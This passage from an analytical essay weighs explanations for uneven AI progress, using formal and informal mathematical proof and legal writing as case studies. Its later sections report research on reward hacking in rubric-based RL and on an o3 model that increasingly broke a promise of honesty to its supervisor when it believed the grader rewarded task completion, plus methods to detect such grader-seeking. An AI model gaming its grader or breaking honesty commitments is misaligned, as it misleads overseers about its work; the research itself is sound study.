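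The tacit-knowledge explanation makes its firmest predictions about what AI will fail to do. Collins found that no laboratory built the new laser from published articles alone. The equivalent forecast would be that, by the end of 2028, no model that has learned only from written records will be able to guide a newcomer through building such a laser. A single success would refute this forecast, provided that everyone had agreed beforehand that the records left out something essential. Otherwise, a supporter could always say that the records contained the knowledge after all. Autor's example of the persuasive paragraph is open to the same defence.

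Data abundance and tacit knowledge are close for third place. Data abundance ranks more pairs of tasks, but that ranking comes mostly from applying its definition, because its supporters have published few forecasts about particular tasks. Scaling laws predict loss precisely but don't predict which tasks a model will be able to do.

The investment firm Founder Collective contrasts translation between the 50 most common languages, which AI has solved, with translation of Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and Canada, where AI is stuck for lack of data. Founder Collective also says that nobody can verify Tlingit translations at scale, so the example fits the verifiability explanation as well as it fits the data explanation. A language with many texts but few speakers available to check translations would be a better test.

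The commercial-effort explanation comes last because nobody outside the companies can see most of what they spend. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a version that would rule out many results. If abilities are independent, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." A large gain on a task that no developer had trained for would refute this. If developers' purchases were published, the explanation could order nearly all of the 36 pairs instead of none.

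A precise forecast can be informative even when it is wrong. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and GPT-6 Astra had passed that by September. Because she gave a number and a date, readers could see how far progress had exceeded her expectations. A forecast of "much longer tasks soon" would have looked correct without revealing that gap.

There is also a historical reason to doubt explanations based on current training methods. Karpathy says that in the 1980s the best guide to which jobs computers would change was whether a programmer could specify the work as explicit rules, as with typing and bookkeeping. He thinks the best guide now is verifiability. In between, economists thought of AI systems as "prediction machines". Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* criticises them for assuming that future systems would be better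 versions of mid-2010s systems. If developers replace RL with a method that learns well from a few unscored examples, verifiability could become as poor a guide as specifiability is now.

### A single general ability

A rival to all five explanations is that models have one general ability, and that raising it improves performance on every task together. Epoch AI calls a world like this "deep". In the opposite, "contingent" world, abilities are independent and developers improve each one separately. Scores could rise together in the contingent world too, because customers want models that are good at many things and developers try to provide them.

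Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so the subject makes only a modest difference. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. When humans take varied mental tests, the first component typically accounts for only 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores.

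Much of this agreement may reflect the passage of time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 configurations of recent models that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. In a related analysis that counted only variation common to the benchmarks, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after Zhu adjusted for release date, though the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have fallen at all. The adjustment also removes real progress, because steady improvement in a general ability would look just like an effect of release date.

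The general factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. RL could explain the drop if it improved some skills much more than others. But the later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend.

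Even a perfect correlation between scores on different tasks would not refute the five explanations. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 70% and 90% in mathematics, and 20%, 21% and 22% at reading clocks. The correlation is exactly 1, and a single component captures all the variation, yet the mathematics score has risen 20 times as fast. The five explanations are about why scores rise faster on some tasks than on others, whereas a correlation only measures whether the same models do well on different tasks.

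Some evidence suggests that one ability does not fully explain models' scores. Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of economically useful work from their scores on the other benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors did better than the average with the simple linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

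*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found a much larger advantage for using several abilities instead of one after adding human scores. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. The version with four abilities predicted missing scores far better than the version with one. It also forecasts that models will reach the level of domain experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and pass the best human performers by mid-2028. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and four of the ten runs gave dates that differed by months or years.

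The variation left after removing the general factor could show whether developers' choices matter. Epoch AI found a second component, on which models score high if they are good at carrying out tasks with software but weak in vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the researcher recognised Anthropic's Claude models in this profile, which also matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. This supports the commercial-effort explanation, but the component was only borderline significant.

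Prunty, Tešić and colleagues found that six AI systems' performance varied more across cognitive abilities than across model families (*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, 2026). Different developers' models therefore share much of their unevenness. We would expect this if the unevenness came from properties of tasks, such as how easy they are to check. The commercial-effort explanation fits the result only if developers have made similar choices.

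General ability is most useful as a baseline. Suppose the past relationship between benchmarks and a general index implies that scores in both formal and informal proof will rise by 20 points by the end of 2028. If formal proof rises by 35 points and informal proof by 20, the extra 15 points favour the verifiability explanation over data abundance. If both rise by 35, general ability has probably grown faster than expected, and the result favours neither explanation.

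## Formal and informal mathematical proof

The verifiability and data-abundance explanations predict opposite results for mathematical proof. The comparison has unusually few confounders because the same theorem can have both a formal proof and an informal one.

A formal proof is computer code. In Lean, the most popular language for such proofs, the author writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems already proved. An informal proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, so it takes such a reader to check it. Anthropic recounts that mathematicians were two months into an intensive review of Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, which Wiles spent a year repairing.

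Automatic checking helps most with long proofs, where even rare mistakes add up. A model working in Lean may make as many mistakes as one writing prose, but Lean immediately flags the failed step, so the model can try another.

However, people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in prose. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) puts Lean's main library, Mathlib, at over two million lines, which cover most undergraduate mathematics but only selected research topics. The data-abundance explanation therefore predicts that AI will be better at informal proof than at formal proof, while the verifiability explanation predicts the reverse.

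### Three Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems a year, worth seven points each, and every solution needs a proof. The AI systems that took part in 2024 used formal methods, as Liu, Yin and colleagues note in *Discover and Prove* (2026). Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did best, reaching silver-medal standard with help from a separate geometry program. According to *ai for mathematicians* (2025), AlphaProof had two main parts, one that translated problem statements from prose into Lean and one that searched for proofs in Lean. Formal proof was then ahead of informal proof, as the verifiability explanation predicts.

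The lead lasted one year. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each submitted prose proofs to human judges and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Two formal systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also reached gold-medal standard. The Harmonic Team (2025) reports in *Aristotle* that its system solved five of the six problems and that the other gold-level AI systems failed on the same last one.

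Harmonic's formal system, Aristotle, and OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model scored equally, but Aristotle needed more preparation. Harmonic's staff had tuned it for contest mathematics and translated each problem statement into Lean by hand. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the Olympiad's president said the organisers could not validate the AI systems' methods or how much computing power they used.

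Liu and colleagues found a much wider gap in favour of prose. Leading language models correctly answered more than 80% of a set of contest problems, while formal provers solved under 10% of them. This comparison favours the language models, because they could reach a right answer through a faulty argument, whereas the provers had to find the answer and prove it. Scarce data is a plausible cause of the provers' difficulty, since the expert-written Lean collections that Liu and colleagues list contain between 100 and 660 problems each.

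The survey *Thinking Machines* (2025) likewise describes proof generation as more brittle than writing ordinary code. Programs can check both, but people have written far more code than Lean proofs. The difference in brittleness therefore favours data abundance over verifiability as the explanation, unless proofs are simply harder to write.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42 at the maths Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. Neither *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) nor *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) specifies whether the proofs were formal. Xiaohongshu's were probably in prose, since the company describes its system as a large language model and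 sent the solutions to the Olympiad's organisers for marking. InternetUA also reports a test by an investor in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, a start-up known for formal proof, all scored 42. Once every leading system gets full marks, the Olympiad can no longer show whether systems that write formal proofs are ahead of those that write in prose.

### Open problems

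Unsolved problems leave more room for a difference between formal and informal proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a large test of formal methods in which the best agent, in May, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing Lean and checking it, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. This supports the verifiability explanation, because checking seems to have mattered more than elaborate search.

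The most celebrated result that month was a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says that the company was evaluating an unreleased model when the model found the disproof. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument in the traditional way, as The Decoder reported in May. One success does not give a success rate, so it cannot show that models were better at writing proofs in prose than in Lean.

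In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Around 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Xena is the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on formal proof. If formal proof had been well ahead of informal proof, we would expect nearly all the manuscripts to include Lean code. But Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some formal versions were complete, so the missing code may partly reflect timing.

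OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). It has since withdrawn three manuscripts, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. This is only weak evidence that papers with Lean code are less likely to contain errors. Even if errors were equally common in papers with and without Lean code, a single error would have had about a 55% chance of being in the papers without it.

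OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows more clearly what Lean adds. The company announced solutions that become infinite in finite time, and gave both a prose proof and a Lean proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call the prose mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that the result is correct, because Lean has checked it. In early December, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and checking it took less than 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

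### How prose and Lean work together

Formal and informal proof are less separate than the forecasts assume, because most formal systems now plan in prose. Aristotle works as follows:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It breaks the proof into lemmas, which are smaller results that build on one another and have short proofs.
3. It translates the statement of each lemma into Lean and corrects any that produce error messages.
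4. A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.
5. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model keeps the lemmas that worked, writes new ones, and repeats the process.

The search in step 4 builds a tree of possible moves. A move may split one goal into several, for example by treating odd and even numbers separately, and the program must prove them all. It concentrates on the most promising move and, within it, on the hardest remaining goal, because a single unprovable goal would make the work on the others useless.

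At the 2025 Olympiad, one of Aristotle's prose drafts confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that decreases at every step. Aristotle fixed the mistake while translating the argument into Lean, and this formal check made the idea from the prose draft reliable. Aristotle's training also combined informal and formal mathematics. Harmonic had more mathematical statements than people could translate, so it built a system to put them into Lean, then used RL to reward proofs that Lean accepted.

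The second mechanism is autoformalisation, in which AI translates an existing prose proof into Lean. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes a method that requires little more than subscriptions to commercial models. He puts papers or books containing the proof in a folder and asks an AI agent to find the version best suited to Lean. Another agent writes a detailed outline. A coordinating agent uses the outline to map which statements depend on which, writes the most important statements in Lean, and freezes them so that no agent can change a theorem to make it easier to prove. Up to 12 agents then write the proofs, while stronger models audit the work and take over the difficult parts. Armstrong says the cheapest model gets about 80% of its Lean right. Lean rejects the invalid steps and other agents fix them, so this rate is workable here, though it would be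 poor for a prose proof.

Developers can also build checkers for prose proofs. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, a language model writes a solution, lists its errors in a report and revises it. When the report lists no errors, the model inserts its answer into a Lean statement and passes the statement to a formal prover. The model checks its work only because it is prompted to. A developer could go further by training a grader on prose proofs that experts have marked, then using the grader's marks as the reward in RL.

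A trained grader would score proofs without Lean, but less reliably. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones. Its J, the measure of verifier accuracy introduced earlier, would be 0.75, while Lean's would be close to 1 for a correctly stated theorem. Accepting flawed proofs is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones, because RL would teach the model to make the kinds of mistakes that the grader misses.

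These mechanisms make the results harder to interpret. A system that writes formal proofs can succeed because it was trained on a lot of prose, and one that works in prose can succeed because its developer trained it on answers or proofs that could be graded.

### Buzzard's forecast and Fermat's Last Theorem

In October 2025 Buzzard wrote a blog post about the obstacles to AI in mathematics. He doubted that language models could manage long proofs in prose. For formal proofs, he named missing definitions as the obstacle, since Lean cannot check a theorem about an object nobody has defined in it. These two concerns correspond to the two explanations. Long prose proofs are hard to trust because nothing checks them automatically, and missing definitions are a shortage of human-written records.

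The second obstacle was overcome within a year. From 7 to 17 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People had expected a Lean proof to take years. Xena's *FLT* (2026) mentions that Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a more modern proof.

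The agents wrote many of the missing definitions. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the people involved supplied no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the theorem. Otherwise they only occasionally encouraged the agents or suggested what to work on first. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part of the argument, but the agents finished it that evening.

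Lean's checking was not enough by itself. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, even though Lean could check their proofs. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the statements, so each agent can see what still needs proving and reuse what others have proved.

The agents also started with human data. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two other human-led projects. Buzzard notes that the proof adds nothing to the mathematics, which he was already 99.9% sure was right. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can translate long proofs into Lean, but not that it finds new proofs more easily in Lean.

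Others soon had similar success with far fewer resources. Armstrong says autoformalisation went from possible to easy in six months. He and his collaborators took about 36 hours to formalise a 145-page paper he had written with the mathematician Vlad Vicol, producing 270,000 lines. His knowledge of the subject could have helped, but Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, had Claude formalise a recent paper in financial mathematics, a field in which he calls himself "quite clueless". Claude finished in three weeks, using a different proof language, Isabelle. By November, Anthropic could repeat the Fermat formalisation in 30 hours instead of 11 days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

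Buzzard's doubt about prose has held up less clearly. In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026), he writes that language models are solving hard problems that people could not solve. Yet Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues found most of the prose in OpenAI's October release impenetrable. Language models can now produce long prose proofs, but readers often cannot tell from reading them whether to believe them.

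### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement means the same as the one in the paper. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, although it would reject any attempted proof.

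A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Liu and colleagues found one in miniF2F, a widely used set of problems for testing formal provers. The original Olympiad problem is to find all the numbers that satisfy an inequality. The Lean version required a proof that every solution lies within a certain range, but not that every number in the range is a solution. Liu and colleagues repaired about 15 errors in miniF2F's 244 problems and about 20 in another set of 149, although experts had written both sets.

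A related problem is that the Lean code for the October manuscripts does not always match the prose. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13%, for which the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled. Avigad and colleagues add that for many of the other theorems, the prose and Lean versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

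Such mismatches are harder to find when AI has also written the definitions, which Buzzard said in 2025 were in short supply. In November Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of code contain the definitions needed to understand the theorem, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it.

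Even so, reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. Taylor says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that AI had formalised his own papers correctly. For a famous theorem, a program can also compare the statement with an existing version, as Anthropic did to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib. Most new results have no existing version to compare with, so a machine can only partly check their formal proofs.

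### Which forecast did better

Neither explanation consistently predicted whether formal or informal proof would lead. Formal proof led at the 2024 Olympiad, as the verifiability explanation predicts. Informal proof then improved faster and caught up by 2025, which fits the data abundance explanation. In 2026, translation into Lean improved so quickly that formal proof caught up on much research mathematics too. Avigad and colleagues now describe AI as remarkably good at both. We would expect such broad improvement if a general ability were growing, and it favours neither explanation.

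Models' success at proofs written in prose is also weaker evidence for the data-abundance explanation than it appears. Developers often train models on problems with a known final answer, and the skills may carry over to proofs. If they do, informal proof has benefited from automatic checking of answers, even though no program checks the proofs themselves.

Machine-written Lean supports the verifiability explanation more than the data-abundance explanation. Taylor recalls that in February 2026 formalising a paper was "far from trivial" and that the resulting code was extremely poor. By October, Armstrong was calling it easy. People probably didn't write enough new Lean in those eight months to explain the change. AI wrote a great deal, but this material is useful for training only because Lean can reject invalid proofs. Counting it as evidence for data abundance would make the two explanations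 almost impossible to distinguish.

Better models and greater investment could also explain the speed of the change, since Lean's checker was available all along. Every large formalisation described here also began with a prose proof. Armstrong recommends giving the agents several accounts of a theorem if they exist, which suggests the amount of human writing still matters.

A researcher could test how much the written record matters by choosing theorems of similar length and difficulty, half with detailed proofs in several textbooks and half with proofs that experts know but nobody has written out in full. If agents formalised both groups equally well, automatic checking would better explain their success. If they did much worse on the second group, the lack of detailed written proofs would still be limiting them, even with Lean checking every step.

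## Legal judgment and writing: plentiful text without an agreed checker

Law and writing are the opposite of formal proof: they offer centuries of text to learn from but no agreed way to check the result. Competent lawyers disagree about who should win a case, and competent readers disagree about which of two drafts is better. The data-abundance explanation predicts fast progress in both fields. The verifiability explanation predicts slow progress unless developers can build a reliable grader, which they have been trying to do with rubrics.

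### How far experts agree

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews research on grading legal answers. In 1968, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean the professors never differed. In Germany, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 exam scripts with a model solution. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

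Averaging helps a great deal. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58, averaging the grades of three professors gives a reliability of 0.81, and averaging 17 gives 0.96, the figure the 1968 study found. Random differences between graders therefore make checking expensive but not impossible. Averaging can't settle a real difference of opinion. If half of all lawyers think a client should settle and half think the client should fight, a larger panel only measures the split more exactly. No test against such a panel could show that a model's advice was better than a lawyer's.

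Lawyers agree much more when they check legal reasoning against a list of issues than when they judge a document as a whole. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked whether pieces of legal reasoning covered a list of issues correctly, and their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues asked 51 lawyers which of two pieces of legal work was better. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others only 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

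### Applying a rule and exercising judgment

Parts of legal work are easy to check. A program can look up whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation appears in it, and a lawyer can compare a contract clause with a list of statutory requirements. Other parts require judgment, such as applying a loose legal standard like reasonable care or advising a client on what to do.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. A driver badly injured his passenger in a state where neither of them lived, and the judge must choose between the law of that state and the law of their shared home state. Kansas caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap, so the passenger would get $750,000 under Nebraska law. In half the versions the court sits in Wyoming, which has a simple rule that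 the law of the state where the accident happened applies. In the others it sits in South Dakota, which has a standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The older GPT-4.1 scored 50%, because it always chose the state where the people lived, even under Wyoming's rule.

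Posner and Saran doubt that the judges made so many mistakes. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, and a judge could reasonably decide that the place of the accident mattered most. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the designers read the law as requiring it in 46%, and the shortfall was about twice as large under the standard as under the rule. GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it can apply a clear rule reliably, but not that it uses discretion better than a judge, because there is no agreed answer key for discretion. The 200 runs are also more like asking one person 200 times than asking 200 judges.

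*Judge AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had also decided. In one version, precedent favoured upholding the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, the students 91% of the time, and the judges 40% of the time, though few judges saw that version. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it decide as the judges did.

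The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. This fits the tacit-knowledge explanation, because published opinions omit some of the reasons judges act on. But sympathy may be a bias rather than a skill, in which case lacking it doesn't make the model any worse. A better test would use a task where experience clearly improves the result, such as predicting which settlement offers the other side will accept.

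### How rubric training works

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a method for using rubrics in RL:

1. Experts or a strong model write a rubric for each task. Gunjal and colleagues had models write 7 to 20 criteria per task, usually with a good answer to work from.
2. The model in training writes several drafts. Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
3. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria each draft meets.
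4. A program combines these decisions into one score.
5. RL makes drafts like those that scored above the group's average more likely, and drafts like the others less likely.

The simplest score is a weighted share:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the task is to advise a tenant whose landlord has kept a deposit. The rubric has four criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional points and to pitfalls. The response should state the legal deadline for returning a deposit (1.0), recommend a written demand (0.7), mention the small claims court (0.3) and avoid inventing legal authorities (0.9). The weights add up to 2.9. The model writes four drafts:

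| Draft | Deadline | Demand | Court | No inventions | Score | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.66 | +0.02 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.69 | +0.05 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.90 | +0.26 |
| D | No | No | No | Yes | 0.31 | −0.33 |

Training will mostly push the model towards drafts like C, as the developer wants. But B, which cites a case that does not exist, scores higher than A, which is short but sound. A tenant who relied on B could be embarrassed in court. The scoring weights are at fault, not the judge, because they let two minor points make up for a serious error.

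Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, was up to 31% higher than that of a copy trained with a judge that rated each response out of ten without a rubric. On multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was up to 7%. In the best version, the judge read the rubric and gave the response a single overall rating instead of adding up fixed weights.

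A smaller experiment compares learning from examples with learning from scores. The table shows how different kinds of training on HealthBench material affected the model's score on 1,000 other conversations from the same set.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge rates without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
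| RL, rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL, rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| RL, rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Training on scores improved the model more than training on expert examples did, which supports the verifiability explanation over the data-abundance one. But the test itself used rubrics, so it favoured models trained to meet them. Judges working without a rubric might have ranked the responses differently.

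### When the score rises and the work gets worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that this can happen. The researchers trained the same kind of small model on medical and science questions, and checked the judge's decisions with a panel of three leading models.

The first problem came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. As training went on, it credited the model with meeting more and more criteria, but the panel often disagreed. Of the medical criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit, the panel unanimously rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion.

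The second problem remained even with the stronger judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's medical responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics probably caused this by rewarding additions. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can easily list what a good response should contain, but not every way it could be padded or wrong. The experiment used a small model and a panel of AI models, so it can't show how large this effect is in leading models or whether human readers would agree with the panel.

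*JudgmentBench* suggests that rubrics also miss much of what lawyers value. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either compared the drafts in pairs or scored them with a rubric written by legal experts. Lawyers chose the draft from the higher level in 66.9% of direct comparisons, but gave it the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

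J, the measure of verifier accuracy, is about 0.34 (0.669 − 0.331) for a lawyer who compares drafts and about 0.08 for a lawyer who uses a rubric. In theory, a model would need about four times as many attempts to learn as much from the rubric scores as from the comparisons.

Averaging the lawyers' judgments corrected most of the errors in the comparisons but not in the rubric scores. When Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task, the ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, and the ranking from rubrics only 0.150. Pooling would have cancelled out most random errors, so the rubrics must have missed most of the difference between the drafts. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, drafts from different levels got the same score.

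However, the better drafts also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the top level, so some of the apparent advantage of comparisons may reflect a preference for longer documents.

Judge models have their own weaknesses in law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and graded judgments that other models had written for an exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board. According to Nagl, it gave three judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100, whereas the examiners failed all three with 8 to 37. Nagl also describes an experiment with Thai bar exam essays in which examiners disagreed on points the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 judge models, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority view, and none reproduced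 the defensible minority view. RL with such a judge would teach a model to write what the majority of examiners favor.

Newer model judges do better when the criteria are narrow. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three models marked 341 criteria for answers to legal research questions. The models' agreement with the attorneys' majority, corrected for chance, was between 0.708 and 0.726, compared with 0.644 for the attorneys. Nagl warns that these figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that on narrow questions like these, a model can replace an attorney as a marker without adding much error.

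### Pleasing the grader

A model might learn to seek the grader's approval rather than do good work. Ordinary tests cannot detect this, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents that reversed the two preferences. Any difference in the copies' behavior showed how far the model followed the grader. The documents had to describe both parties because, in earlier trials that described only one, models had inferred that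 the others wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from one RL run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with its supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards finishing | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
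|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

During RL, the model became far more responsive to its estimate of the grader's preferences. Its responsiveness also increased on harmless matters of programming style, although the increase varied between tasks.

These were programming tasks, so the result does not measure how far models tailor essays or legal advice to their graders. The incentive to do so may be greater there, because it is fairly hard to pass automated tests without doing the job, while a judge model may reward a confident tone, familiar headings or length. A model that had learned to produce these features would score better on every benchmark with a similar judge, even if its work had not improved.

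Developers can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each response twice, with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between their scores widens, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge, because the gap would stay constant if one judge just scored more generously. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to use them.

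### Current scores on legal work

The legal AI company Harvey publishes a benchmark that imitates assignments at a large law firm. The model receives an instruction and a client's documents and has to produce a piece of work for review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). One task is to review the contracts of a company that is for sale and report which ones a change of owner would affect. Two organisations run the benchmark on Harvey's 120 private tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses three judge models and gives no credit for work that contains a serious invention or misstatement. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses two judges and has no separate check for such errors. In both, a task passes only if the work meets every criterion.

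| Model | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis | Serious errors per task | Tasks passed, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | Not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | 16.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | 23.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 | 18.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | 5.0% |

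Gemini 4 Argon leads Vals AI's ranking with 27.1% of tasks and 96.3% of criteria.

The large gap between the share of criteria met and the share of tasks passed is partly arithmetic. If a task had 30 independent criteria and a model met each with a probability of 95%, it would meet all of them only 21% of the time. Judges' mistakes compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that a document met, a flawless document would fail 26% of the time. The highest achievable score is therefore probably below 100%. Without scores for human lawyers on the same tasks, we can't tell from either share how close the models are to them.

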